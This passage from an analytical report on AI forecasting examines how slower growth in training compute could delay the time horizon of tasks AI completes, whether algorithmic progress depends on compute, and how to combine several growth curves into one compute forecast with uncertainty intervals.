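where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Dividing the other equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^κ / A^β. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, A's growth settles at the rate that keeps this ratio constant, which is κ/β times the growth of E. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is

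growth of Y = γ × (1 + κ/β) × growth of compute

The time horizon and compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ has been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. Adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and data raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers do not consider the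 test decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2029–30 rate. Compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. This is a kinked exponential, in which compute still grows by a constant factor in the slow phase, but a smaller one.

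AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. It is longer because the 80% time horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. For example, if the time horizon's growth rate halves, each remaining doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, and a milestone ten doublings away is delayed by almost six years.

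Both milestones fall after 2030, where OpenAI's projection ends, so the seven-year delay depends heavily on the assumption about later growth. OpenAI's plans for the next few years still fit the first part of the path. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects data-centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, compared with 3x a year in 2024 and 2025, and better chips would make compute grow faster than capacity.

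The delay is also sensitive to the shape of the relationship between compute and time horizon. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues applied a power transform to compute, which allows for diminishing returns. The fit improved only slightly, from 95% to 97%, but the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The simplified result would be a poor guide to additive growth, because it implies that time horizons would stop growing if compute did. In the original equation, researchers who run the same amount of experiments every year keep improving their algorithms, though ever more slowly. The simplified result works while compute grows quickly, because A's growth rate then settles within months. Under constant yearly additions, that rate would settle much more slowly, so the simplified result would exaggerate the delay.

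### Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute

In their time-horizon model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic research. If AI systems could instead do the research themselves and make rapid progress without more compute, a slowdown in compute would matter much less. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute and that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year.

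The direct evidence on whether labour can replace compute is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useless without each other, and above one, they replace each other fairly easily. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute in the ordinary way, but −0.10, close to zero, when they measured it as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

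The results differ because experiments at the frontier need more compute as models grow. More labour can make up for scarce compute if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but not if they have to test ideas at nearly full scale, in which case the time-horizon model is roughly right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. It suggests that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour or twice the compute.

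Algorithmic progress can also depend on compute if an improvement helps only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a log scale at 2023 compute levels, to two such improvements. They are the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating results to larger scales.

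If that is right, slower growth in training compute would hold back algorithmic progress even if researchers had plenty of compute for experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, raises the same possibility but has too little data to test it. It assumes that progress is the same at every scale.

On balance, the evidence suggests that progress depends to some extent on compute, but it doesn't support the strict proportionality that the seven-year figure is based on. A slowdown in compute growth would probably delay long-task milestones, but the length of the delay is much less certain.

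### Combining several forms in one forecast

A growth forecast should include the years of data it is based on, because the choice of years can determine whether linear or exponential growth fits better. When Epoch AI modeled yearly counts of notable models, a straight line fit better than an exponential for data starting in 2010, but the exponential fit better for data starting in 2000, with a BIC of 112 against 124. Epoch used exponential growth in its median case and linear growth in its conservative one, so its range of forecasts reflects both possibilities.

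Averaging growth rates does not have the same effect as running some simulations at each rate. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of growth, 3.4x and 6.3x a year, which lead to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of about 12 after four years. They averaged the estimates to 4.1x and added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. Almost none of their simulations can therefore have used a rate as high as 6.3x, even though they gave that estimate a quarter of the weight. Using 6.3x in a quarter of the simulations and 3.4x in the others would be better. Forecasters can include slower forms of growth in the same way.

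Suppose a forecaster predicting the compute of the largest training run gives 60% probability to the multiplicative curve from the start of this section, 30% to λ = 0.1 and 10% to additive growth. These weights are only illustrative. Each curve also needs its own margin of error, because the estimate of today's level may be off by a factor of 3 and the growth rate is uncertain. Together, these uncertainties give a 90% margin of about a factor of 3 in January 2027 and a factor of 4 in January 2030.

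| Forecast | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, all three forms | 3.2e27 | 7e26 to 1.0e28 |
| January 2030, all three forms | 1.3e29 | 1.4e27 to 8e29 |
| January 2030, multiplicative only | 2.6e29 | 6e28 to 1.0e30 |

Including the slower forms of growth halves the median forecast for 2030 and lowers the bottom of the interval by a factor of 45. A weighted average of the three curves would not show this, because the multiplicative curve makes up 93% of that average, which is 1.7e29 FLOP.

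The weights should draw on evidence outside the compute record, such as chip orders, power supply and company revenue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends comparing independent trends, which can raise confidence when they agree and signal uncertainty when they diverge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scenario for 2030 in which shortages of hardware, energy and data limit how quickly developers can scale up. A forecaster who considers this scenario likely would give more weight to the slower curves, and one who expects AI to speed up economic growth might add an accelerating curve.

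Intervals also have to be wider for later dates, and they have to widen faster than uncertainty in the growth rate alone would require. In the example, the top of the interval is about 15 times the bottom in January 2027 and nearly 600 times the bottom in January 2030. An error in the growth rate puts the forecast off by the same number of additional orders of magnitude each year, but the gap between two forms of growth widens by more each year. The multiplicative curve and the λ = 0.1 curve differ by a factor of 1.6 in January 2027, 2.4 in January 2028 and 7 in January 2030.
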